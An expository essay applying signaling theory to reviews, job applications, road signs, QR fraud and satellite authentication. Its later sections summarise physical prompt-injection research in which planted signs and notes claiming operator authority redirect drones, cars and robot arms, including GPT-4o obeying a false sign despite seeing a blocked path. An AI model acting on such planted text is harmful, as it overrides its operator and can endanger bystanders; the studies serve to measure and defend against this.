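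Anonymity doesn't always make messages unreliable. Wikipedia depends on anonymous and pseudonymous contributors, but other editors check what they write. Someone who makes a false edit may lose nothing by it but still achieve little, because somebody removes it. In the dealer's inequality, this checking reduces *G*, so it can work even when *L* is close to zero.

Someone who shares another person's post under their own name can still keep *L* low by saying afterwards that they were only passing it on. Marsili also argues that reputation doesn't constrain bots at all, since concern for their standing doesn't guide what they write. That claim now needs some qualification, because Arghal and colleagues' model adjusted its reports when they changed how much the future mattered. But their game gave the model a reputation to manage, which a bot posting under a disposable name doesn't have.

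Reputation also fails when the audience likes the lie. Marsili gives the example of a community of flat-earthers, where sharing a false "proof" that the earth is flat can raise a member's standing, even if the others know that member's name and meet them every day.

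## How much weight should a message get once senders know it counts?

Online reviews give sellers a reputation to protect. But the more a shopping site relies on reviews to rank products, the more a seller gains by buying fake ones, and the less the site can learn from reviews. The same feedback determined how many notices at the fork were false. Walkers there could only obey, ignore or check a notice, whereas a shopping site can give reviews any weight, so the question is which weight makes its ranking most accurate.

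*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) distinguishes two traits that affect what a receiver sees. A person's *natural action* is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability* is how easily they can improve on it. For a seller, the natural action is the rating that genuine customers would give. A high rating can come from a good product or from a ready supply of fake reviews, and a receiver can't tell which from the rating alone. As the stakes rise, ratings carry more information about gaming ability and less about quality.

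Fake reviews make ratings less informative because some sellers inflate their ratings more than others. If every seller added the same amount, the site could subtract it and the fake reviews would do no harm.

New observers can also make a signal less informative for existing ones. If landlords start to use credit scores, for example, borrowers have more reason to game their scores, and banks may learn less from those scores.

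### Using the ratings less than they deserve

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out the best weight in a simple model. Let *η* be a product's genuine rating, *γ* its seller's gaming ability, *β* the weight that the site gives to ratings, and *m* how easy ratings are to manipulate in general. The rating that the site sees is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*.

The site gives the product a prominence of *βx* plus a constant. The target is *η*, and the site's error is the squared difference between the two.

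Suppose *m* is 1, and *η* and *γ* are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. A seller with a gaming ability of 2 then adds 2 points at a weight of 1 and 1 point at a weight of 0.5. If the site ignores ratings, nobody buys fake reviews, so the ratings match quality perfectly. A naive site would therefore give them a weight of 1. Once it does, half the variation in ratings comes from fake reviews, and the best weight for those ratings is 0.5.

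When sellers respond to a weight of *β*, the best weight for the resulting ratings is 1/(1 + *β*²). If a site starts with a weight of 1 and keeps correcting it, the weight goes to 0.5, then to 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point, because 0.68 is the best weight for the ratings that a weight of 0.68 produces.

It isn't the best weight to choose in the first place, though. The site's average error is

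(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴,

where the first part comes from responding too little to real differences in quality and the second from responding to fakes. The sum is smallest at 0.59. The table divides the error differently, into what would remain even if the site made the best use of the ratings it received, and what it adds by using another weight.

| Weight on ratings | Error that the best use of these ratings would leave | Extra error from using another weight | Total error |
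|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 does little harm, because 0.68 is the best weight for the ratings the site starts with. It also reduces cheating, which improves the ratings. Lowering the weight by 0.01 adds about 0.0004 to the error by moving away from the best weight for those ratings, but removes about 0.0064 by improving the ratings.

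Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below any positive fixed point, whether or not gaming ability is correlated with quality. When the two are uncorrelated, the best weight is never less than about 79% of the fixed point, however easy manipulation becomes. With several signals, they suggest cutting the weight more for those that are easier to manipulate. A lender might therefore rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they are using this month.

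The result can reverse if the receiver values gaming ability itself. A college, for example, may want students who are good at preparing for tests, since that could help them in later courses. In the example with *m* at 1, the receiver should give the signal more weight than at the fixed point when gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the receiver is looking for.

*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compares similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The score gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did in college. Preparation may have taught them something useful, or some able students may not have bothered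 with the low-stakes test. Either way, a receiver shouldn't assume that effort aimed at a signal is wasted or misleading.

### The temptation to use everything

Suppose the site announces a weight of 0.59, and sellers believe it and buy fake reviews accordingly. Once the ratings are in, the best weight for them is 0.74. Using it would cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258, so the site has a reason to break its word. But if sellers expect that, they will buy more fake reviews, and the site will end up back at 0.68 with an error of 0.318. The railway that keeps inspecting tickets when hardly anyone cheats has the same problem, because each inspection looks wasteful even though the rule is good.

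A dominant search engine or shopping site may be able to stick to such a rule, since sellers adjust to its policy specifically. Competition makes this harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data will lose out to banks that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik expect the same to happen to colleges that underuse test scores. They therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point, and think improving on it could take government intervention or collusion.

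A receiver can also limit how it responds to messages by arranging to see less. Whitmeyer (2019) finds that in a large class of games where the receiver has two possible actions, limiting what it can observe works as well as full commitment to how it will act. Colleges that make test scores optional may be doing something like this. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik show that, under broad conditions, a college that could commit to how it uses scores would gain nothing by making them optional. But they point out that students may not trust what a college announces, and a college can't use a score it never receives.

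However, the receiver has to hide the right information. If the shopping site blurred every rating with random noise, it would have less reason to rely on the ratings, but it would also know less. At any fixed point in this example, the error is 1 minus the weight, so enough noise to lower the weight to 0.59 would raise the error to 0.41, which is worse than doing nothing. A model by Ian Ball, which Frankel and Kartik discuss, has a more promising arrangement. A separate body commits to a formula that combines the data into one score, and the decision-maker then uses the score as best it can.

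### Three warnings from one innkeeper

Receivers often have several cheap signals to combine. Suppose a walker at the fork can consult a paper notice, a chalk arrow, a message board and the logbook in a hut. Each one carries a warning on 80% of the days when the bridge is out and on 10% of the days when it is fine. A warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8, and an all-clear has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

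The walker can multiply these ratios if the channels are independent, meaning that, given whether the bridge is out, an error in one channel doesn't make an error in another more likely. The bridge is out 1 day in 50, so by Bayes' rule one warning raises the chance that it is out to 14%, two raise it to 57%, and three raise it to 91%.

Suppose the notice, the arrow and the message board all carry warnings, but the logbook contains a report that the bridge is fine. A walker who treats all four as independent multiplies 8 × 8 × 8 × 0.22 to get about 114, and concludes that the bridge is probably out. But if the innkeeper controls the first three, they should count as one message at most.

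| Where the three warnings come from | Their combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the bridge is out, given the logbook's all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 512 | 70% |
| One source as reliable as a single channel, copied to the others | 8 | 3.5% |
| An innkeeper who posts them whatever the state of the bridge | 1 | 0.5% |

The walker usually won't know which row applies, and even a slight suspicion should change their estimate a lot. Suppose the channels are independent on most days, but on a random 1 day in 100 the innkeeper takes over the first three and posts warnings on all of them. On days when the bridge is fine, three warnings and an all-clear in the logbook then occur together about eleven times as often as they would from honest mistakes alone. Given those four reports, the chance that the bridge is out falls from 70% to 18%.

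This also limits how strong the evidence from agreeing messages can be, however many there are. If the innkeeper could take over every channel on 1 day in 100, all the channels would carry a false warning on at least 1% of the days when the bridge was sound, so the likelihood ratio of a unanimous warning could never exceed 100. The walker could never be more than 67% sure that the bridge was out, even with a thousand warnings. To be more certain, she would need a channel that the innkeeper couldn't take over.

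Many messages depend partly on earlier ones. The walker should then ask how much more likely the second message would be if the claim were true than if it were false, *given the first message*. An automatic copy has a ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence. If the board's moderator always reposts true notices but catches and omits half of the false ones, a repost has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, which makes it some evidence, but much weaker than an independent warning.

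In *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained models on 464 job advertisements, 164 of which anti-slavery charities had linked to confirmed cases of forced labor. Models that used only one kind of feature, such as the text or the images, did well, scoring from 0.87 to 0.97. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random deceptive advertisement as riskier than a random legitimate one. Combining different kinds of feature from the same advertisement added little.

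Even two independent bell-curve measures with scores of 0.87 and 0.97 would reach only about 0.99 together, so there was little room to improve. A small gain is therefore weak evidence that the measures depend on each other, even though one recruiter produces the whole advertisement. A bigger worry is how long the detector will work, because readability and risky keywords were among its best clues, and a recruiter who learns this can ask a language model to rewrite the text.

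### When a tailored application became free

In the shopping site example, making manipulation ten times as easy (*m* = 10) lowers the best weight from 0.59 to 0.16. Ratings then remove only 23% of the error the site would make without them, down from 71%. A similar change has recently happened to written job applications.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, along with 2.7 million applications for them. Applicants send a short proposal and a bid. The researchers had a language model grade proposals from 0 to 18 on how well they fitted the job, with extra weight on tailoring. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The model graded all the applications from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and a large sample of later ones.

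Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to favor higher-scoring proposals, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on the average application, but that time seems to have worked much like the diploma in Spence's model.

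In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals at the click of a button. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these, the ones workers spent longer on scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but a high score no longer predicted a five-star result. By spring 2024 the value of a standard deviation in score had dropped to $14.85.

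Employers may still have been trusting good proposals too much at that point. But only 1,659 hires in the later sample have the necessary data, which is too few to rule out a link about half as strong as the old one.

To estimate who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT. In the model, able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with proposals that carry no information.

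| | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Workers' total gains from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gains | up by less than 1% |

Able workers lose out partly because they tend to need higher pay to take a job, so they do badly when applicants compete mainly on price. Visible features such as a worker's reputation on the site don't make up for this, since they explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers hire worse workers but pay less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

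These figures come from a simulated market, not from what happened after 2022. The simulation assumes employers have no new way to tell applicants apart, so it may overstate the harm if they find one. It also infers ability largely from the effort workers put into their proposals. Real winning bids fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, though language models could have lowered them in other ways. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) reports consistent evidence from the rival site Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, clients in the job categories most exposed to AI gave less weight to workers' skills and experience and more to price.

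When a signal becomes easier to send, it can become more or less informative, depending on which senders benefit most. Suppose an expert's pitch scores 6 and a novice's scores 4. If a writing tool adds 1 point to the expert's score and 3 to the novice's, both score 7 and the receiver can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows from 2 points to 4.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) found both patterns. They had 343 people write pitches for jobs or start-ups, in one field the writers knew and one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Evaluators with experience in the field then judged which writers were experts. ChatGPT made the evaluators' errors 4% to 9% larger on average and made them more willing to pay for costlier evidence such as background checks. But for writers from non-English-speaking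 countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and the evaluators became more accurate. The evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, but real employers often don't.

Receivers can also shift their attention to the parts of a message that are still hard to produce. In two field experiments on cover letters, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages, which had less influence on recruiters.

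On Freelancer.com, the time workers spent on an application predicted a five-star result in 2024 almost as strongly as it did before ChatGPT. Employers can't see this time, but the site records it and could show it to them. If it did, applicants would have a reason to leave the job posting open for a while before applying, even if they weren't working on the application.

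## What does an instruction found in the environment tell its reader?

An environmental instruction is text or a symbol in the physical world that tells whoever reads it what to do, such as a sign reading "Road closed, turn left." A driver who doubts the sign can hardly ever question the person who put it up, whereas an employer who doubts a written proposal can interview the applicant.

An instruction found in the environment implies both a fact and its author's standing to give the instruction. A "Road closed" sign, for example, implies that the road is closed and that whoever put it up has the right to direct drivers. A reader can accept one claim without the other. A stranger's "Wet paint" note on a bench is worth heeding even though the stranger has no authority over the bench. "Pay here" on a parking meter depends almost entirely on standing, because the driver needs to know that the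 money will go to whoever has the right to collect it. Some facts exist only because an authority declares them. If a resident puts up a one-way sign to keep traffic out of the street, the sign is false even if the idea is sensible, because the resident has no authority to make the street one-way.

Standing also supports the factual claim, because a road crew usually knows which roads are closed and has little reason to lie. Suppose road crews' closure signs are right 95% of the time and pranksters' signs never are. If 2% of official-looking signs are pranks, a driver who sees one can be 93% sure that the road is closed. If a third are pranks, the figure falls to 63%.

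A reader can also use the factual claim and decide for itself what to do. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot guided by a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The researchers edited photographs of warning signs to remove the instructions, such as where not to walk, and left only general words like "danger". The model still identified what the signs were for, and its navigation judgments were not much worse.

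### Why the usual guarantees are weak

A sign lacks most of the checks that keep speakers honest. Its author is absent and often unknown, so the reader can't ask how the author knows or complain later, and the author may have no reputation to lose.

The text also stays in place after the facts change. Suppose a flood closes a path for two days and the warden takes another two days to remove the notice. The notice is then false on half the days it is up, although nobody has lied.

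Everyone who passes a sign can read it, so forging one costs little per reader. If the innkeeper spends 5 on a false notice that 500 walkers read, and she gains 2 from each one who obeys, she profits as long as more than one in 200 obeys.

An instruction found in the environment also leaves readers to work out whether its author meant it for them. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* with three signs that all tell a driver to turn right. One leads around a roadblock, another is about parking, and a malicious one leads off a cliff. Because the wording is identical, the driver needs other information to tell the signs apart.

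An official style is weak evidence that an instruction is genuine, because anyone with a printer can copy a council's lettering and logo for about what the council pays to produce the original.

### Why most signs are true anyway

People routinely obey signs and rarely regret it, because whoever puts up a sign usually wants what the reader wants. A café owner who puts out a "Wet floor" sign doesn't want customers to slip, and would gain nothing by putting it on a dry floor. Most passers-by don't gain from misdirecting strangers either, so few people have a motive to forge a sign.

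Legal penalties can deter many of the rest, because the gain from a prank is small. If a prankster gets amusement worth 10 from a fake road sign, a 1% chance of a 2,000 fine is enough to deter him.

The surroundings also help a reader judge whether an instruction is genuine. A driver who reads "Road closed" expects to see barriers, workers or other cars turning back, and roadworks are harder to fake than a printed sign.

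Most signs are therefore like a warning color with few mimics, which predators can heed without inspecting each animal. If one detour sign in 1,000 is false and obeying it wastes 20 minutes, a perfect check would save a driver an average of 1.2 seconds per sign. Obeying without checking is then sensible because forgers are rare, but the sign itself doesn't show how rare they are.

### Stickers on parking meters

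Forgers are more common where they can make money from a false sign. In January 2022, police in Austin, Texas, warned drivers about fraudulent payment codes on more than two dozen public parking meters. Drivers who scanned the codes reached a website that took card payments for the fraudsters.

The usual protections hardly apply to such a sticker. The fraudster wants the driver's money, is hard to trace, and needs only a sheet of stickers. Drivers expect to pay at a parking meter, so the sticker's location doesn't reveal the fraud, and they can't read the pattern of squares themselves.

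Austin's parking meters didn't take payment by code, so every payment code on them was fake. To decide whether to trust one, a driver needed to know how often payment codes on Austin meters were genuine. The share of meters that had been tampered with would have been falsely reassuring, since few had a sticker. Drivers had probably learned to trust payment codes in restaurants and shops, where most are genuine.

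In Britain, the reporting service Action Fraud received 784 reports of fraudulent codes in the year to April 2025, with losses of almost £3.5 million. The average loss was about £4,500 per report, far more than a parking fee, because thieves who have someone's card details can keep using them. Action Fraud said the fraud was most frequent in car parks, though its total also includes codes found elsewhere, such as in emails.

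### What happens when machines read signs

Robots, drones and cars that use vision-language models can read signs meant for people, so planted text can redirect them. Security researchers call this *prompt injection* because the model treats text it comes across as if it were part of its instructions.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL, on three tasks. In the first, the model chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, where the wrong choice was a roof with people on it. In the second, a drone had to find a particular police car. In the third, the model decided what a car should do, for example while pedestrians were crossing in front of it. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the team ran the drone tasks in simulators and the driving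 task on real driving photographs and a small robot car. The table shows how often the models made the choice the false sign was meant to produce.

| Task | Type of test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, false sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, false sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | Simulated | 0% | 73% | 16% | 66% |
| Drone search | Simulated | 0% | 92% | 15% | 93% |
| Driving | Real photographs, signs added digitally | 6% | 82% | 29% | 55% |
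| Robot car in a corridor | Real, with printed signs | 4% | 88–93% | 17% | 42–54% |

InternVL seems less easily misled by signs than GPT-4o at driving, but it also made the wrong choice in 29% of cases with no sign present. The robot car's figures count driving commands given in response to photographs from its camera, not crashes. In simulated flights, a drone that had always chosen the safe roof chose the unsafe one in 92% of runs once the unsafe roof had a false sign. The researchers had tuned the signs to the models, and plainer signs often failed.

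GPT-4o's explanations reveal more than the percentages. In the corridor, it reported that another vehicle was in front and that moving forward could cause a collision. It then told the car to go ahead because the sign suggested that this was safe. The surroundings showed that the sign was false, and the model described them correctly but gave the sign more weight.

That much weight is hard to justify. Suppose the camera image makes it 99% certain that the way is blocked, and the agent also sees a "go ahead" sign that is forty times as common in clear corridors as in blocked ones. By the odds rule, the way is still 71% likely to be blocked. Stopping would be right even if a collision were no worse than a needless wait.

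Two other teams found similar effects with other models. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested ten models in a city simulator and an indoor simulator. The models answered questions about what they saw, planned tasks and gave directions. False text succeeded at least 70% of the time in 47 of the 60 combinations of model, task and simulator. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 16% to 35%. On a real ground vehicle, false text succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, depending on which of six models was used. The rates fell with distance. For GPT-4o, the rate dropped from 93% at one meter to 36% at five meters.

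Some of the simulated rates may be too high because Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the response contained the word that the false text was meant to produce. They could have counted a model as fooled when it quoted a sign to report it as suspicious. This matters less for the vehicle, where the model had to choose from a short list of movements.

*Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether false text in a scene could mislead models asked to describe it. The text might say, for example, that a suburban street was a library. The study distinguished models that treated the text as true from those that only mentioned it. The text's average success rates in misleading models were 58% to 67% in virtual offices, homes and streets, and 52% to 56% in photographs of real ones. No robot acted on the descriptions in these tests, but a robot that planned its route from a false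 description could go wrong.

### What the models respond to

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the factual claim from the claim to standing. The researchers gave three models photographs of a real robot's workspace and asked for a plan to put fruit in the correct basket. A printed note on the table pointed to a different outcome. They didn't run the plans on the robot arm.

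Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and in 63% to 80% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the researchers worded the task. With Qwen3-VL-32B, they worked in only 6% to 13%. Notes that stated a different sorting rule without claiming any authority worked in 6% to 38% of trials when the task itself included a sorting rule, and never otherwise.

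Claiming authority made a big difference, although the claim takes only a few extra words and a liar can write them as easily as an operator can. But a plain prohibition on using the correct basket worked in 67% of trials across the three models, even without any mention of authority. Some of the authority notes also ruled out a basket, so part of their effect may come from models being cautious about prohibitions.

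Samarakoon and colleagues also checked how often the models' explanations mentioned the note.

| Model | Explanations that mentioned the note | Success rate when mentioned | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 77% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24% | 21% | 5% |

They interpret the first column as attention and the second as obedience, which would mean that GPT-4o often overlooks notes but usually obeys those it notices. The figures don't quite establish that, because a model that reads a note and silently dismisses it looks the same as one that never noticed it. A model that obeys has to mention the note to explain its choice, so the 77% may overstate how often GPT-4o obeys the notes it notices.

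### The opposite mistake

A robot that ignored all text would avoid being misled by false signs but would also miss true warnings. Chang and colleagues tested seven models on images to which they had digitally added helpful or misleading text. A helpful text might warn that a microwave was out of order, while a misleading one might tell a robot to throw a credit card away. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 65% of the helpful texts and 8% of the misleading ones. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts, but it also followed only 4% of the helpful ones, even though it was good at reading text in images. Across the tests, most models followed misleading texts more readily than helpful ones.

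Models that control a robot's movements directly may also seem safer than they are. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, mainly in simulation. When a visual cue such as a sign or an arrow pointed to one task and the robot's instructions specified another, no model completed the cue's task. But even when told to follow the cue, the models completed at most 61% of such tasks, so the first result may partly reflect a lack of skill.

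Without instructions, the models completed the cue's task in 32% to 60% of cases. One of the two models near 60% may not have been following the cue, since it had failed every time it was told to follow one. It may have recognized a scene from its training and done the usual task.

### Newer models and a missing test

Most of the models in these experiments are from 2024 and 2025. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested more recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra, as agents that write code to control a robot arm. Planted instructions succeeded in nine or ten of eleven simulated cases, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. No model refused or asked for confirmation. The instructions were in emails, software updates and messages from the robot's own software, which the agent had to read to do the user's task. So newer models can still be gullible about planted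 text, but these tests don't show how they would treat a paper sign.

In signaling terms, models that obey false signs respond to the form of an instruction without accounting for how often that form is forged. In the case of the notes on Samarakoon and colleagues' table, the operator had just given the model a command directly, and a real operator who changed her mind would probably say so directly too. A printed note that overrules her is therefore weak evidence of what she wants, however official it sounds. A model that ignores every sign makes a related mistake, because it gives a warning on a locked machine no more weight than a scrap of paper on the pavement.

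This diagnosis fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly, because none varied how common forgeries were. A direct test would be to show a model the same sign in two places, tell it that forged signs are common in one and almost unknown in the other, and see whether its response changes. Testing people on the same signs would also help, since some of them might obey too.

Machine readers may also make forgery more profitable. Predators differ in hunger and experience, so a mimic that fools one bird may not fool the next. Delivery robots running the same model are much more alike, so a sign that fools one is more likely to fool the others, and a forger with access to the model can test a sign before posting it. Burbano and colleagues' signs also worked on images the researchers hadn't used to design them, with success rates of 71% to 91% for GPT-4o. Road signs are trustworthy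 today because few are forged, but that low forgery rate arose when nearly all their readers were people.

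## Could costly or verifiable signs make such instructions trustworthy?

If machine readers make forgery more profitable, people who put up genuine signs will want to distinguish them from fakes, and one option is to make them expensive. Suppose the path wardens replace their paper notices with engraved metal plates that cost 200 each, and walkers learn to trust metal. The innkeeper earns 2 for each walker who obeys a false plate, so one that 500 walkers read can earn her almost 1,000, far more than it costs. The wardens may not think it worth spending 200 to warn of a two-day flood. Most of the plates could then be the innkeeper's, just as only the crook rented the smart van.

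A plate costs the innkeeper no more than it costs the wardens, but an honest signal has to be less worthwhile for a liar to send. Some physical signs come closer to meeting that condition. A warden with a key can put a paper notice in a locked glass case as easily as on a post, but the innkeeper would have to break the glass, and walkers would see the damage. A road crew can block a lane with concrete in daylight, while a prankster would have to hire a crane and risk being questioned.

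### Penalties and patrols

Legal penalties only work if the author can be caught. A small chance of a fine may deter a prankster, but not a thief who takes £4,500 with a false payment code. If the chance of getting caught were 1%, the penalty would have to be more than £450,000 to outweigh the gain, so catching more thieves is likely to work better than raising the fine.

The innkeeper is hard to catch because walkers who obey her notice never see the bridge. Someone has to check the notices against the bridge's actual condition, which helps even if they never learn who wrote the false ones. Suppose a false notice stays up for ten days on average. If a warden visited the fork every day and removed any false notices, they would be up on roughly 0.5% of the good days instead of 5%. That would raise the chance that a notice is true from 25% to 77%.

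This assumes that the innkeeper doesn't replace them. She might, because a notice that costs 5 could earn her up to 100 from just one day's 50 readers. But she would then have to visit the fork every day as well, which would make her much easier to catch.

### What a digital signature proves

An honest author can produce a digital signature with almost no effort, but it is extremely hard for anyone else to produce. The signature relies on two linked numbers called keys. The warden keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a notice, the warden's computer combines the private key with the exact text to produce a third number, the signature. The warden prints this under the text as a square code.

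A walker's phone then runs a test on the text, the signature and the public key. The test succeeds only if someone made that signature from that text with the matching private key. If the innkeeper changes "left" to "right", the test fails. The public key can be used to check signatures but not to make them, so the wardens can safely give it to everyone, including the innkeeper.

The phone also needs the right public key, or the innkeeper could make her own pair of keys and call herself the path authority. The usual solution is a certificate, in which a body the phone already trusts signs a statement that a particular key belongs to a particular organization.

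A robot can also use ordinary software to check a signature before a language model reads the notice, so the official-sounding wording that swayed some models in the experiments wouldn't help a forger pass the check.

As long as the underlying mathematics holds, a valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message. It doesn't show that the message is true, since a warden can make a mistake or lie. Nor does a certificate show that the key's owner is honest. A sticker on an Austin parking meter could carry a valid signature from "Austin Easy Parking", a company the thief had registered. The driver would still need to know that the city doesn't collect its fees through that company.

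The innkeeper can even deceive walkers with a genuine notice. She could keep a signed one after a flood and put it up again in dry weather, which security engineers call a *replay attack*. Or she could move one to her fork from another where the bridge really is out. Neither trick changes the text, so the signature is still valid.

The wardens can prevent this by including the name of the bridge and the dates in the text they sign. The phone can then check the name against its own position and the dates against its clock. Signatures that expire quickly also help with notices that nobody has taken down. The notice about the flooded path was false half the time it was up. If each signature lasted a day and the warden renewed it every morning of the two-day closure, the notice would outlast the closure by about half a day and be false for only a fifth of the time it was valid. But if the warden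 couldn't get there one morning, the warning would expire while it was still true.

### Signed and unsigned notices at the fork

Suppose half the true notices are now signed. As before, the bridge is out 1 day in 50, and a true notice appears on 80% of those days. Unsigned forgeries appear on 5% of the days when the bridge is intact, and signed ones on 0.05%, perhaps because someone has borrowed a warden's key. The walker gains 20 by heeding a true notice. In the last two columns, the walker loses either 1 by heeding a false one, because the detour is harmless, or 50, because the left-hand track is dangerous.

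| Notice | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the bridge is out | Average gain from heeding it, if a false one costs 1 | Average gain, if a false one costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any notice, before signing began | 16 | 25% | 4.2 | −32.8 |
| Signed | 800 | 94% | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| Unsigned | 8 | 14% | 1.9 | −40.2 |

If the walker loses 1 by following a false notice, she should follow any notice that is more than 1/21, or 4.8%, likely to be true, which includes both signed and unsigned ones. If she loses 50, the threshold rises to 50/70, or 71%, and she should follow only the signed ones. In this second case, before signing began, she would have had to ignore every notice, including the true ones.

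Signing makes the unsigned notices less credible, even though the number of forgeries hasn't risen, because it removes half the true notices from the unsigned group but almost none of the false ones. If forgers carry on as before and the wardens sign more than about 85% of the true notices, an unsigned notice will no longer justify even the harmless detour.

Some unsigned warnings will still be true, and the people who write them may be the first to know. A hiker who finds the bridge gone can leave a note at the fork hours before a warden hears about it, but she has no key to sign it with. With one walker a day, there are 80 true unsigned notices and 490 false ones in 10,000 days. Ignoring the true ones causes a loss of 80 × 20 = 1,600. If each false notice would cause only a harmless detour, a loss of 1, ignoring all unsigned notices leaves walkers 1,110 worse off overall. If each would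 cause a loss of 50, ignoring them all avoids a loss of 24,500 and leaves walkers 22,900 better off.

The wardens could reduce that drawback by giving keys to hut keepers and mountain guides, but each extra key could be stolen, and a thief with a private key can sign anything. If signed forgeries became as common as unsigned ones, the chance that the bridge was out would be only 14% after a signed notice, the same as after an unsigned one. Walkers who still thought the chance was 94% would lose 40 on average each time they followed a signed notice to the dangerous track.

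The wardens would then have to revoke the key, which means telling every phone to reject it. A phone without reception wouldn't get the message. Revocation would also invalidate any true notices signed with that key until someone signed them again.

### Authentic satellites and false positions

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, illustrates these limits. berthub.eu's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* explains that a receiver needs both the digital contents of the satellites' signals and the exact time the signals arrive. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), available since July 2025, protects the contents but not the arrival time.

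It works a little differently from the signed notice. A satellite broadcasts its data, then a short code computed from the data with a secret key. About 30 seconds later, it broadcasts the key. The receiver uses the key to recompute the code and checks that the two codes match. Once the key is public, anyone can make matching codes, so the receiver must reject codes that arrive too late. Receivers check all later keys against a root key, which is protected by a digital signature.

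The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that the service doesn't guarantee that the position a receiver computes is authentic. Unless certified systems supplement the service, people may use it only where a failure couldn't injure anyone. It also authenticates data from satellites whose official status is "Unhealthy", so an authentic message may be one that a receiver shouldn't use.

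An attacker can capture signals from real satellites and rebroadcast them nearby, just as the innkeeper moves a genuine notice. A receiver that picks up the rebroadcast then shows the wrong time or place, according to the European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026).

Galileo's main defense against old recordings is to compare the time in the signal with the receiver's own clock, typically allowing a difference of 30 seconds. In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the clocks of two commercial and two open-source receivers and got recorded signals through authentication without breaking the cryptography. A phone that checks the dates on a signed notice depends on its clock in the same way, and one that checks the notice's location depends on its satellite receiver.

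A failed check doesn't prove forgery either. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports a Finnish finding that strong jamming can degrade the authentication service. A receiver that treated every unauthenticated signal as fake would therefore sometimes reject genuine ones.

The service is still useful. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, says that it makes spoofing significantly harder but doesn't prevent it. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph (a device that records driving times) with this function, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

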